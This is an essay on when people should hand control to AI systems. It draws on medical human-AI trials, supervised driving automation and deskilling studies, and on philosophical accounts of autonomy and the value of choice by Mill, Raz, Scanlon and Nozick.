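*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people and AI systems working on the same task separately and together. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

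People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so the meta-analysis is largely a study of overrides. Showing people an explanation of the AI's answer, or how confident it was, made no significant difference.

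Those experiments are old by AI standards, so recent medical trials are a better guide to what a patient could expect. Most of them test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One of the first randomised trials appeared in 2024, and *AI Consilium*, a later paper on medical second opinions, identifies the model tested as GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians in the trial had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those who could consult the model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it.

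*AI Consilium* (2026) also summarises a later trial on managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone.

Designing the system for teamwork seems to help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently. The AI then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. The gap between the teams and the AI alone was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could miss a real difference of a few points.

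The gap was wider in *RareLens* (2026), which tested a system for diagnosing and managing rare diseases. Physicians handled 0.8 per cent of cases successfully from start to finish on their own and 10 per cent with the system's help, while the system alone handled 21.3 per cent. The help made physicians about twelve times as successful, but they still succeeded less than half as often as the system did alone. The researchers were testing their own system, so its advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

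The table sets these trials beside two experiments from the meta-analysis, which used the same set-up for two different tasks.

| Task | People alone | Together | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Diagnosis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
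| Rare diseases, start to finish | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The bird task is the only one here in which people did better than the system alone, and the only one in which the combination beat both. The newer trials therefore fit the pattern of the meta-analysis quite well, but the system now often does better than people on written medical cases.

In the largest of the recent trials, doctors lost some of the AI's advantage because they often left out good recommendations it had made. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from real requests that general physicians had sent to specialists. The paper's 2026 version includes a randomised trial in which 101 American physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better when AI was available, but they still scored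 lower than many AI systems working alone.

Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the missing recommendations would have made the combined plans better than either the physicians' or the AI's. This is encouraging, but combining plans is easier afterwards, when the specialists' ratings are available. A physician in the middle of a case has to tell good suggestions from bad ones without those ratings.

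The AI systems also needed checking. Following their advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, usually because the advice left out something important. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

Some doctors do filter AI advice well. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5 per cent of the relevant guidelines on their own and 70 per cent after seeing an AI's recommendations. They made very few changes for the worse. One physician rightly overrode the AI's advice to start a patient on thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed the diagnosis. But nine physicians are too few to show how common such successes are.

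Doctors can also stay wrong after hearing good advice. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their wrong first diagnoses after seeing an AI's suggestions. They left the rest uncorrected, although the AI must have been wrong about some of these patients too.

The way a system presents its advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised study of radiology cases, found that physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the format of the advice had a large effect overall. The meta-analysis found that explanations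 had no such effect on average, so it is too early to say which presentation works best.

### What written cases leave out

In most of these trials, the doctor and the system read the same written case, so the doctor never knows a decisive fact that the system lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a clinic, she might notice that the patient is confused, or learn from his wife that he stopped taking his tablets a month ago. The trials therefore probably underestimate how useful it would be to let doctors override the system in a clinic.

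They also overstate the system's ability, because somebody had to examine the patient and write up the case before the system could score 90 per cent. A patient who types her own symptoms into a chatbot may leave out the one that matters. However, experts in the older studies often had extra information about the people they were judging and still rarely beat a formula.

Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked nearly 400 radiologists in real hospitals as they read more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They agreed with the AI 84 per cent of the time when it flagged a clot and 97 per cent of the time when it found none. They rejected 30 per cent of the flagged clots at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, and others rejected almost none.

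The radiologists may have disagreed with the system less over time because they had learned when it was reliable, or because they had stopped checking it properly. Patients' death rates did not change, which is mildly reassuring, but they are a crude measure of how well someone reads scans.

Goldsmith-Pinkham also looked at what happened after radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54 per cent of the follow-up scans within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of those overrides were probably false alarms, but others may have been correct, since treatment could have cleared the clot by then. The patients who had another scan also may not have been typical.

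When a doctor uses a proven system, it would be sensible to let the system's answer stand unless the doctor can name a fact that the system lacks. The patient should probably ask what information the doctor has about her that the system lacks before she asks how confident the doctor feels. This rule would have permitted the good judges' overrides and prevented many of the bad ones. It works less well when the system's record is poor or unknown, because the doctor may be better than the system.

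### Why attention fades

A doctor can usually take a few minutes to review a recommendation, but the driver of a Level 2 car may have a second or two to correct the car's mistake, so she must already be watching the road. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising these cars leads to attention fatigue and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

Suppose a driver has to take over from an automated system once every 12,000 miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, she spends 400 hours watching it between takeovers. Each uneventful hour gives her more reason to think she could safely glance at her phone, and she would nearly always be right. If the system were more reliable, she would spend even longer watching between takeovers and get less practice at them.

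A driver who pays less attention as the system improves can cancel out the improvement. Suppose the system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 per cent of them, so she misses one every million miles. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a dangerous mistake only every 100,000 miles. If she relaxes and catches only 90 per cent, she still misses one every million miles. If she catches only half, she misses one every 200,000 miles, and the car is five times as dangerous as it was before the improvement.

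Those catch rates are invented, but there is good evidence that drivers look away. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4 per cent of their gaze at the road when driving manually and 41.2 per cent when the car drove itself. When the car signalled them to take over, many first looked at the instruments, which drew about 40 per cent of their gaze.

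Cai and colleagues tested 34 drivers in a simulator built around a real Peugeot. The simulated car had Level 3 automation and sometimes prompted them to take over. Unlike in most earlier studies, the drivers had no other tasks to distract them. They looked at the road consistently when they were driving, but still spent long periods looking at the car's display while the car drove itself.

This may not be a lapse of attention, because the display showed upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. But a driver looking at a tablet can't see a child step into the road. Cai and colleagues also point to fatal Tesla crashes in 2016 and 2018, in which the drivers did not stay attentive despite warnings and the cars could not handle the situation themselves.

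Telling drivers to concentrate harder is unlikely to help, since the warnings in those cars already told them to. An alternative is to divide the work in advance, so that nobody has to watch a machine that rarely needs help. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. On average, the combinations did better than either people or AI alone, but with so few experiments the result could easily be due to chance.

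The careful driver can divide the work this way because she can decide trip by trip. If she knows that a road to her sister's house floods after heavy rain, she can check the forecast and drive herself by a different route. She makes this decision before she leaves, with time to think and information the car may not have. Once she is in a driverless taxi, she loses nothing useful by reading a book. Deciding before the trip seems a better way to keep the final say than sitting behind the wheel of a Level 2 car for 400 hours, waiting for it to make a mistake.

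### Losing the skill to take over

People who rarely do a task may get worse at it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and in the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795) to 22.4 per cent (of 648). If lost skill caused the drop, about 6 in every 100 patients went home with an adenoma that the same doctors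 would have found a few months earlier.

It may have had other causes, since the study was not randomised and the patients in the second period might have been healthier or come for different reasons. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to learn, although doctors who had come to rely on the machine could start searching less carefully within days.

A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before they had AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were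 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

The Norwegian study was better planned, because the researchers set it up in advance and followed each doctor through all three phases. But it was small, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The results of both studies are therefore consistent with a modest loss of skill, but there may also have been none.

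Learning with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so the difference may have come from the doctors themselves rather than their training.

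Whether lost skill harms a patient depends on how often her doctor has to work without the system. Suppose AI raises detection by 5 percentage points when it is running, and relying on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is not. Patients then gain on average if the system is running for more than about 55 per cent of procedures. Lost skill would matter little in a hospital where the system fails one day a year. But the AI brought no measurable gain for the experienced Norwegian doctors even when it was running, and in that case any loss of skill would leave patients worse off.

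Lost skill matters more if the doctor's job is to check the system. She needs to be able to read a scan to notice that the system has misread it. If she loses that skill, her patients could be worse off every day, not only when the system stops working. A hospital that keeps doctors as a safeguard should have them work unaided regularly and test how well they do.

The careful driver is in a better position than these patients, at least if she makes only some of her trips by taxi. Suppose she has 1.5 injury crashes per million miles and the taxi has Waymo's 0.67. If she hands over half of her miles, her own crash rate on the other half would have to rise by more than 50 per cent, to about 2.3, to bring her total risk back to what it was when she did all the driving. If she hands over nine tenths, her own rate would have to rise to about 9, six times what it is now.

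These figures are right only if the trips she keeps are no harder than the ones she gives up. The trips she keeps may well be harder, because driverless taxis do not go everywhere and the trips they don't cover could be the ones on icy country roads. If so, she would do her hardest driving with little practice. She could drive herself now and then in easy conditions to stay in practice, though this would be slightly less safe than taking a driverless taxi, or she could avoid driving on ice.

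Someone who never has to drive again is no less safe if she forgets how, but her lost skill could still matter to other people. When Waymo's cars stalled during San Francisco's blackout, the city still had plenty of people who could drive a bus or an ambulance, or give a neighbour a lift. In a city where nearly everyone had given up driving twenty years earlier, a failure of the whole fleet would be a much more serious emergency.

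One person's practice adds almost nothing to this reserve, so she has little reason to keep driving for its sake. A city doesn't need every resident to be able to drive, because it could pay a few thousand people to stay in practice, as it pays firefighters to train for fires most of them will seldom see. This would probably be much safer than having everyone else keep driving.

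## Why control might matter for its own sake

Suppose the careful driver now has excellent evidence about herself. She and the people around her would be safer if she took the taxi, and she could never improve on its driving by overriding it. Steps 1 to 3 of the argument are then true, and control does not help her avoid crashes. Step 4, that she would lose nothing of comparable weight by handing over control, could still be false if driving herself is worth something apart from its effect on safety.

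### What a passenger still controls

A passenger might want to control where she goes, how the car gets there, or whether someone else drives. In a driverless taxi, she gives up control only over how the car gets there, since she chose both the destination and the taxi.

Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, divide driving in a similar way, following the traffic psychologist John Michon. Strategic control covers the purpose of the trip, the route and the choice of vehicle. Tactical control covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operational control covers the pedals and the steering wheel. A driverless taxi takes over the manoeuvres and the pedals, and it usually picks the route too. This could matter to someone who avoids certain roads to protect her privacy.

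A patient can also keep control of the goal and hand over the execution, deciding for herself whether a longer life is worth months of nausea while letting the surgeon decide where to cut. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries* describes a model of medicine in which doctors are experts on facts but not on values, and suggests that this division may be a mistake, because patients can benefit from hearing what their doctors think is worthwhile.

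The division is also unclear because carrying out a task involves small decisions about what matters. A surgeon who finds that a tumour has spread has to decide whether to continue. Driving involves choosing how much room to leave a cyclist, and Santoni de Sio and Fossa think such driving habits express moral values, including care for vulnerable people. A considerate driver who takes a taxi therefore loses one way of being considerate, even if the taxi leaves cyclists just as much room.

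### Doing things oneself

The classic defence of choosing for oneself is the third chapter of Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859. Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. He means this argument to hold even when following others is safer. He admits that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

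Mill also imagines "automatons in human form" that build houses, grow corn and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. These automatons replace the people themselves, so his point doesn't directly apply to automating a task. Someone who lets a machine grow her corn still has to decide how to spend her time. Mill cares how much of her conduct she determines by her own judgement. A commuter who drives the same road every morning while thinking about something else might exercise more judgement by reading a difficult book in a taxi.

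In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give a person any experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do things and not just feel as if we were doing them. The refusal may also reflect a dislike of leaving a familiar life. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine they were already in such a machine, roughly half chose to stay.

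A taxi ride really happens, so it is closer to Nozick's "result machine" than to his experience machine. The result machine would produce in the world whatever result a person would have produced herself. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. That is a good reason for someone who wants to be a novelist not to let a machine write her novel. But hardly anyone wants to count a trip to the dentist as their own achievement, so it is a poor reason to refuse a ride there.

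Some people, though, value driving for its own sake. In *Why We Drive* (2020), Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who also worked as a motorcycle mechanic, defends driving as a skilled activity. A good driver feels the road through the car, almost as if the car were part of her body, and drivers at a busy junction cooperate by reading each other's intentions. A passenger does neither, even if she arrives sooner. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also hold that steering and braking in one's own way can be a form of self-expression.

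Crawford's defence explains better than Mill's why someone might want to do the driving themselves. But it applies much better to a mountain road than to forty minutes in a traffic queue. It is also a reason to drive sometimes, not on every trip, just as a keen cook can still eat in restaurants.

### Being the author of one's life

The philosopher Joseph Raz was concerned more with how a whole life goes than with single tasks. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains Raz's view that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life". Such a person needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

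For Raz, an autonomous person must have some options with lasting effects on her life, such as which career to follow. He gives the example of a man trapped in a pit, who isn't autonomous because he can make only trivial choices. Deciding when to change lanes is about as trivial as those choices, but deciding whether to become a lorry driver is not. Driverless lorries could therefore take away an option that shapes someone's life, whereas driverless taxis take no such option from the careful driver.

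Raz's theory of authority also explains why step 4 is needed as well as step 2. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers how to justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He requires, among other things, that the person subject to authority would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the authority than by following her own judgement, and that acting on those reasons correctly matters more than deciding for herself. A brilliant matchmaker might meet only the first requirement, since most people want to choose whom they marry even if they choose worse. A taxi gives no orders, so the theory doesn't strictly cover it, but when to brake seems a clear case in which getting the decision right matters more than making it oneself.

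### What choosing does for the chooser

In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, T. M. Scanlon distinguished several ways in which having a choice can be good for someone. The first is its instrumental value. Ordering for himself at a restaurant is useful because he usually knows what he will enjoy. This value depends on the circumstances, since in an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he might get a better meal by letting one of them order.

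Choice can also have what Scanlon calls demonstrative value, because the result reflects the person who chose. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to get something she liked if she picked it. This value can be negative. Scanlon might prefer not to be the one who decides whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. A driver might likewise be relieved not to have to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash.

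The third kind of value is symbolic. If people normally make a certain choice for themselves, denying it to someone implies that she isn't competent to make it. Scanlon might order his own dinner, and eat a worse one, to avoid publicly admitting how little he knows about food. For driving, this value depends on whether other people still drive. If an 80-year-old woman's children take away her keys while her neighbours still drive, she has reason to feel humiliated. But if the whole street has switched to taxis, riding in one doesn't imply that she is incompetent.

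Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, applies this to patients and points out that the opportunity to choose is what matters here, whether or not the patient uses it. A man who asks his daughter to choose his treatment isn't demeaned, but he would be if the doctor went to her first because he was old. Walker adds that an offer to respect a patient's choice only if it is made in the approved way isn't a real opportunity. A hospital could therefore let a very accurate system recommend everyone's treatment without insulting anybody, as long as all patients could refuse.

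These accounts disagree about what the same person loses by handing over different tasks:

| Why control might matter | Driving | Choosing a treatment | Paying household bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercising one's judgement (Mill) | A small loss if she uses her judgement elsewhere | A larger loss, because she has to decide what she wants from the rest of her life | Almost none |
| Being author of one's life (Raz) | Small, unless her work or way of life depends on driving | Large if the treatment has lasting effects | None by itself |
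| Getting what one wants (Scanlon) | None for safety, perhaps some for comfort | Depends on whether she knows best what would suit her | None if the software pays correctly |
| Expressing oneself (Scanlon) | Large for an enthusiast | Large if the choice reflects her faith or her family | None for most people |
| One's standing (Scanlon) | Large if only she has to stop | Large if doctors let other patients choose | Large if her family thinks she can't cope |
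| Doing, not just getting results (Nozick) | Large only if she values the driving itself | Small, because she mostly wants to get well | None |
| Using a skill (Crawford) | Large on a good road | None for her, but some for her surgeon | Almost none |

The patient has most to lose by giving up the choice of goal. She loses little if a system identifies her disease, but she would lose a great deal if it also chose her treatment. A driving enthusiast has most to lose by giving up the driving itself, and choosing the destination doesn't make up for it.

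Scanlon notes that people disagree sharply about the value of a choice. Some resent having to wear a seat belt, whereas he considers the loss of freedom trivial. In arguments about laws and institutions, he says, we have to use a rough standard value for each kind of choice. A person deciding for herself can use what the choice is worth to her. She can still misjudge that worth, for example if she says she loves driving but comes home furious every evening.

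He also suggests that a law may restrict people for their own good when four conditions hold. The choice is likely to cause them a very serious loss, they are bad at avoiding that loss when they choose for themselves, they would lose little demonstrative value, and the tendency to choose badly is common enough that the law singles out no group as inferior. A ban on driving would probably not meet the first condition. At the crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, an average driver who covers 12,000 miles a year has an injury crash about once in 22 years, and most injuries are minor. For driving enthusiasts, a ban would also fail the condition about demonstrative value. The case for a ban therefore has to depend mainly on the danger to other people.

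### Choosing not to choose

An airline passenger trusts a pilot with her life for ten hours, and nobody thinks this makes her less free. She wants to cross the Atlantic, knows she can't fly a plane, and picks a sensible way to get there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that "autonomy" can describe either a person as a whole or one area of her life. The passenger gives up control of one area, the flight, which lets her live the life she chose.

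People sometimes delegate against their own later wishes. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A driver might give a friend her keys before a party and tell him not to return them. Her choice seems a clear exercise of autonomy, because she knows her judgement will be worse after four drinks. Such a choice is less clearly autonomous when the person's later judgement will be just as sound. If a woman of 60 signs an agreement that lets a system choose all her treatment at 80, and at 80 she calmly changes her mind, enforcing the agreement would look more like one person ruling another.

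Insisting that people decide everything can also be oppressive. Manson cites evidence that many patients would happily leave decisions to their doctors, and cites a critic who describes current consent procedures as a kind of "mandatory autonomy". A frightened patient who would rather trust her doctor may gain nothing from having to read about six kinds of chemotherapy.

Driverless cars can also give people control they never had. A blind man already can't drive, but a driverless car could let him visit a friend without asking anyone for a lift. Santoni de Sio and Fossa list further gains, including time to do other things while travelling and more freedom to live far from work. They stress that blind and disabled people will benefit only if companies design the cars with them in mind.

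Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, argues that these gains conflict with the value of making one's own driving decisions. People who can't drive need full automation, while drivers who want to keep making decisions seem better served by sharing control with the car. But the conflict arises mostly when a single vehicle has to suit both groups. A city can have both driverless taxis and ordinary cars, and someone who enjoys driving would probably rather have an ordinary car than one she has to supervise.

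Hiring a pilot is also an unusually easy case of handing over control. The passenger has no flying skill to lose, the arrangement ends when the plane lands, and she can take the train home instead of flying again.

### Delegation that is hard to undo

Someone who takes a driverless taxi today can drive tomorrow, so she still controls whether to delegate. She gradually loses that control if she sells her car and lets her skill fade. Other people's choices could also remove it, since driving schools and garages might close once most of their customers had gone. A delegation she could once reverse may therefore become permanent without her ever choosing that. Wall argues in *Autonomy and Options* that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with welcoming every technological change. Supporting autonomy doesn't require society to preserve every old option,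 since few people can now travel to work by horse and their lives are not noticeably less their own.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill considered the extreme case of slavery. He denied that a person could sell himself as a slave, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Someone who gives up driving remains free in nearly every other part of her life, so her case is very different. A permanent promise to follow a system's advice about work, marriage and medicine would be much closer to slavery.

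Small delegations are harder to judge because each one seems harmless. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon describes someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms she hasn't read so that her computer will stop interrupting her. She has chosen, but under conditions that make the choice a poor guide to what she wants. Over ten years, she might similarly let software choose her route, groceries, news and the wording of her letters, though she might never have agreed to all of these at once.

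Suppose someone makes 100 kinds of small decision and needs to keep about 30 of them to go on exercising her judgement. She can hand over 70 without losing anything Mill would care about, but each further one leaves her with less practice than she needs. No particular decision is special, so if she considers them one at a time, she will almost always decide she can spare the next one. She would do better to look occasionally at what she still decides for herself.

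On Burra's account of Raz's view, a person's options should include both trivial and important ones, and should let her use all the capacities that human beings naturally want to use, such as moving about and imagining. By this standard, someone who gives up driving but plays the violin and raises two children still has plenty of options, but a person might not if she gives up driving, lets software answer her friends and spends the time she saves watching whatever it plays next.

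### Whose crash is it?

Handing over control also affects whether she can fairly be blamed for harm the car does. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that it would be wrong to blame a passenger for failing to prevent a crash she had no real chance of preventing. If the state blamed her, that would be a kind of defamation, because it would publicly accuse her of causing a death through inattention when she hadn't.

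They think she is still responsible for choosing to use a car that she knew might hurt someone. They propose that all users of driverless cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, since they all take much the same risk. The alternative is to hold her responsible for that particular crash, although she did only what thousands of luckier passengers also did.

This raises the problem of moral luck, the question of whether a person can deserve more blame because of events beyond her control. Suppose two drivers speed down the same street, and one of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Thomas Nagel thought the driver who kills the child has far more to blame himself for than the other. But he also thought a driver who was entirely without fault would have nothing to blame himself for, however terrible he felt. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver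 is entirely without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly puts others at risk. They find it absurd that luck should greatly increase a driver's blame if he is even slightly at fault, but have no effect if he is faultless.

This is a good objection to a sudden jump in blame, but Nagel's defenders could avoid the jump by saying that bad luck increases blame in proportion to the original fault. A passenger who chose the safest car available would then deserve very little blame even if someone died, while a drunk driver would deserve a lot.

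A user can be free of blame and still be more than a spectator. The Prindle Institute's *Driving with the Machine* describes a ride in a Tesla whose owner, Charlie, supervises its self-driving software and thinks of himself and the software as a team. He says he would feel completely responsible if he hit someone while he wasn't paying attention. The essay argues that even a blameless user should feel a special regret about having taken the car out, which might move her to apologise or make amends.

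A taxi passenger doesn't have to supervise in this way, but she too might think that the cyclist would be alive if she had stayed at home. A bus passenger has less reason to think this, because the bus would have run without her. So although the taxi passenger didn't do the harm herself, she has a connection with it that a passer-by lacks.

Avoiding blame can therefore be a reason to hand over control, at least a selfish one. Killing a child can ruin a driver's life even when she did nothing wrong, and she might reasonably want to avoid that. But avoiding blame can't justify putting other people in more danger. If the Case A driver, who is safer than the system, hands over control so that any crash will be the company's fault, she puts others at greater risk to keep her conscience clean. A doctor does much the same if, to avoid being sued, she follows a recommendation she has good reason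 to think is wrong.

Other people feel that driving and accepting the blame is more honourable. There is something admirable in this, and a family that has lost someone may badly want a person to explain what happened. But the average driver in the worked cases does five times as much harm to others as the system does, and hardly any cyclist would accept that extra risk just so that a person could take the blame. The law could require the company to investigate, explain and pay compensation. The driver would also be responsible for choosing the more dangerous option, so she can't claim that taking the blame is a favour to the people she might hit.

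### Agency at other people's risk

Mill defended acting on one's own judgement only "so long as it is at their own risk and peril", and called this condition indispensable. Someone driving on a public road doesn't meet it, because other people bear part of the risk. Her skill and independence may be just as valuable to her on a road full of children leaving school as on an empty desert track, even though she puts the children at risk.

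An enthusiast who gives up driving for the sake of cyclists makes a real sacrifice, even if she is right to make it. Raz's theory suggests otherwise. Burra explains that for Raz, autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it for something good, so losing the option to do wrong takes away nothing important. On this view, a driver whose driving wrongs other people gives up nothing that matters by stopping. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* finds Raz's claim too strong.

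Some of the decisions a driver gives up were not entirely hers to make. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that if each owner could decide how their car distributes harm in an unavoidable crash, cyclists and elderly pedestrians might systematically fare worse without having had any say. They argue that public bodies that represent everyone should make such decisions. The same reasoning applies, with lower stakes, to how close a car may pass to other people. A driver has a strong claim to choose where she goes, but a much weaker claim to choose how much danger her trip poses to strangers.

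## Is aversion to losing control rational?

Suppose the careful driver has read the crash figures, accepts that she would probably be safer in the taxi, and still doesn't want to get in. She may overestimate her influence on events. She may doubt that the system is as good as its record. Or she may prefer to decide for herself even when the expected result is the same or worse, which is the strict meaning of aversion to losing control.

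A driver may refuse to hand over control because of a false belief about her influence, a doubt about the system, or a preference for deciding herself. She keeps driving in each case, but the reasons should be judged differently. The false belief is a mistake, and she should drop it once she learns the facts. The doubt is as reasonable as the evidence behind it. The preference can't be true or false, but acting on it may do more harm than it is worth.

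In a 2017 Pew poll that Shariff and colleagues cite, 42 per cent of people reluctant to ride in driverless cars gave lack of trust as their reason, 30 per cent gave safety and only 9 per cent gave enjoyment of driving. But people don't always know their own reasons, and someone who says "I don't trust it" may simply dislike not being in charge.

### Overestimating one's own influence

In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer introduced the term "illusion of control" for acting as if one could influence pure chance. Clark and Wohl describe her best-known experiment in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (2021). Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Langer let 27 people choose their ticket and gave 26 others a ticket that matched one somebody else had chosen. Just before the draw, she asked them how much they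 would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

In another experiment, Langer revealed the three numbers on people's lottery tickets, to some over several days and to others all at once. She then offered to swap each ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Sixty-four per cent of those who had learned their numbers gradually kept their ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. This is closer to the driver's situation, because the people who kept their tickets turned down a better chance.

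But someone may ask a high price for her lottery ticket without overrating her odds. She may like the football player on it, or dread seeing the ticket win after she sells it. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to exchange one lottery ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed. Over 90 per cent agreed to the same offer for pens. The researchers' controls ruled out the explanation that the students thought their own tickets more likely to win, and they concluded that the students were avoiding possible regret.

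In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested whether choice causes an illusion of control. In one, people received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. Those who chose their number bet 21 cents on average, and so did those whose number the computer picked. In a few later experiments, people who chose did think they were more likely to win, but only because some of them already believed the option they chose was lucky. Klusowski and colleagues conclude that choice doesn't seem to cause the illusion. Clark and Wohl think this may be a little unfair to Langer, because people often pick birthdays as their lottery numbers, and a free choice lets them act on such superstitions.

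Unlike a lottery player, a driver does influence her outcome, in this case whether she crashes. Clark and Wohl say something similar about poker players, who overestimate their skill but are right that skill matters. A careful driver's most likely mistake is therefore to overestimate her influence. She may forget how many crashes begin with somebody else's error, or rate her own driving too highly, as most people do.

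Her record may encourage this. In 1975 Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and found that those who did well early on thought they were better at it. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with a smaller effect than the researchers expected, and one with mixed results. Ten years without an injury crash is like a long run of early wins, though most average drivers would have the same record.

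A false belief in control can also do some good. Clark and Wohl describe patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can cause intense anxiety. The patients panicked less when they thought they could reduce the gas by turning a dial, although the dial did nothing. A dummy brake pedal might similarly calm a nervous taxi passenger, but the company would be deceiving her about something she might rely on in an emergency.

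### Doubting the machine

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people react to seeing an algorithm make mistakes. Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students had done, based on the students' application data. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model perform were especially reluctant to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who had made the same mistake.

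Some of this aversion could be reasonable, because one mistake can be stronger evidence of future mistakes when a machine makes it than when a person does. A person who misjudges a corner may have been tired and will probably judge it correctly tomorrow, but software may make the same mistake every time, and so may every other car that runs it, as happened with the Waymo that drove into a flooded road.

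This defence doesn't work when someone has seen both records, because the records already include the mistakes. If the careful driver watches a video of one more injury crash, Waymo's total goes from about 180 to 181 and its rate rises by about half a per cent. If the video changes her mind, she is giving that crash far more weight than any of the other 180.

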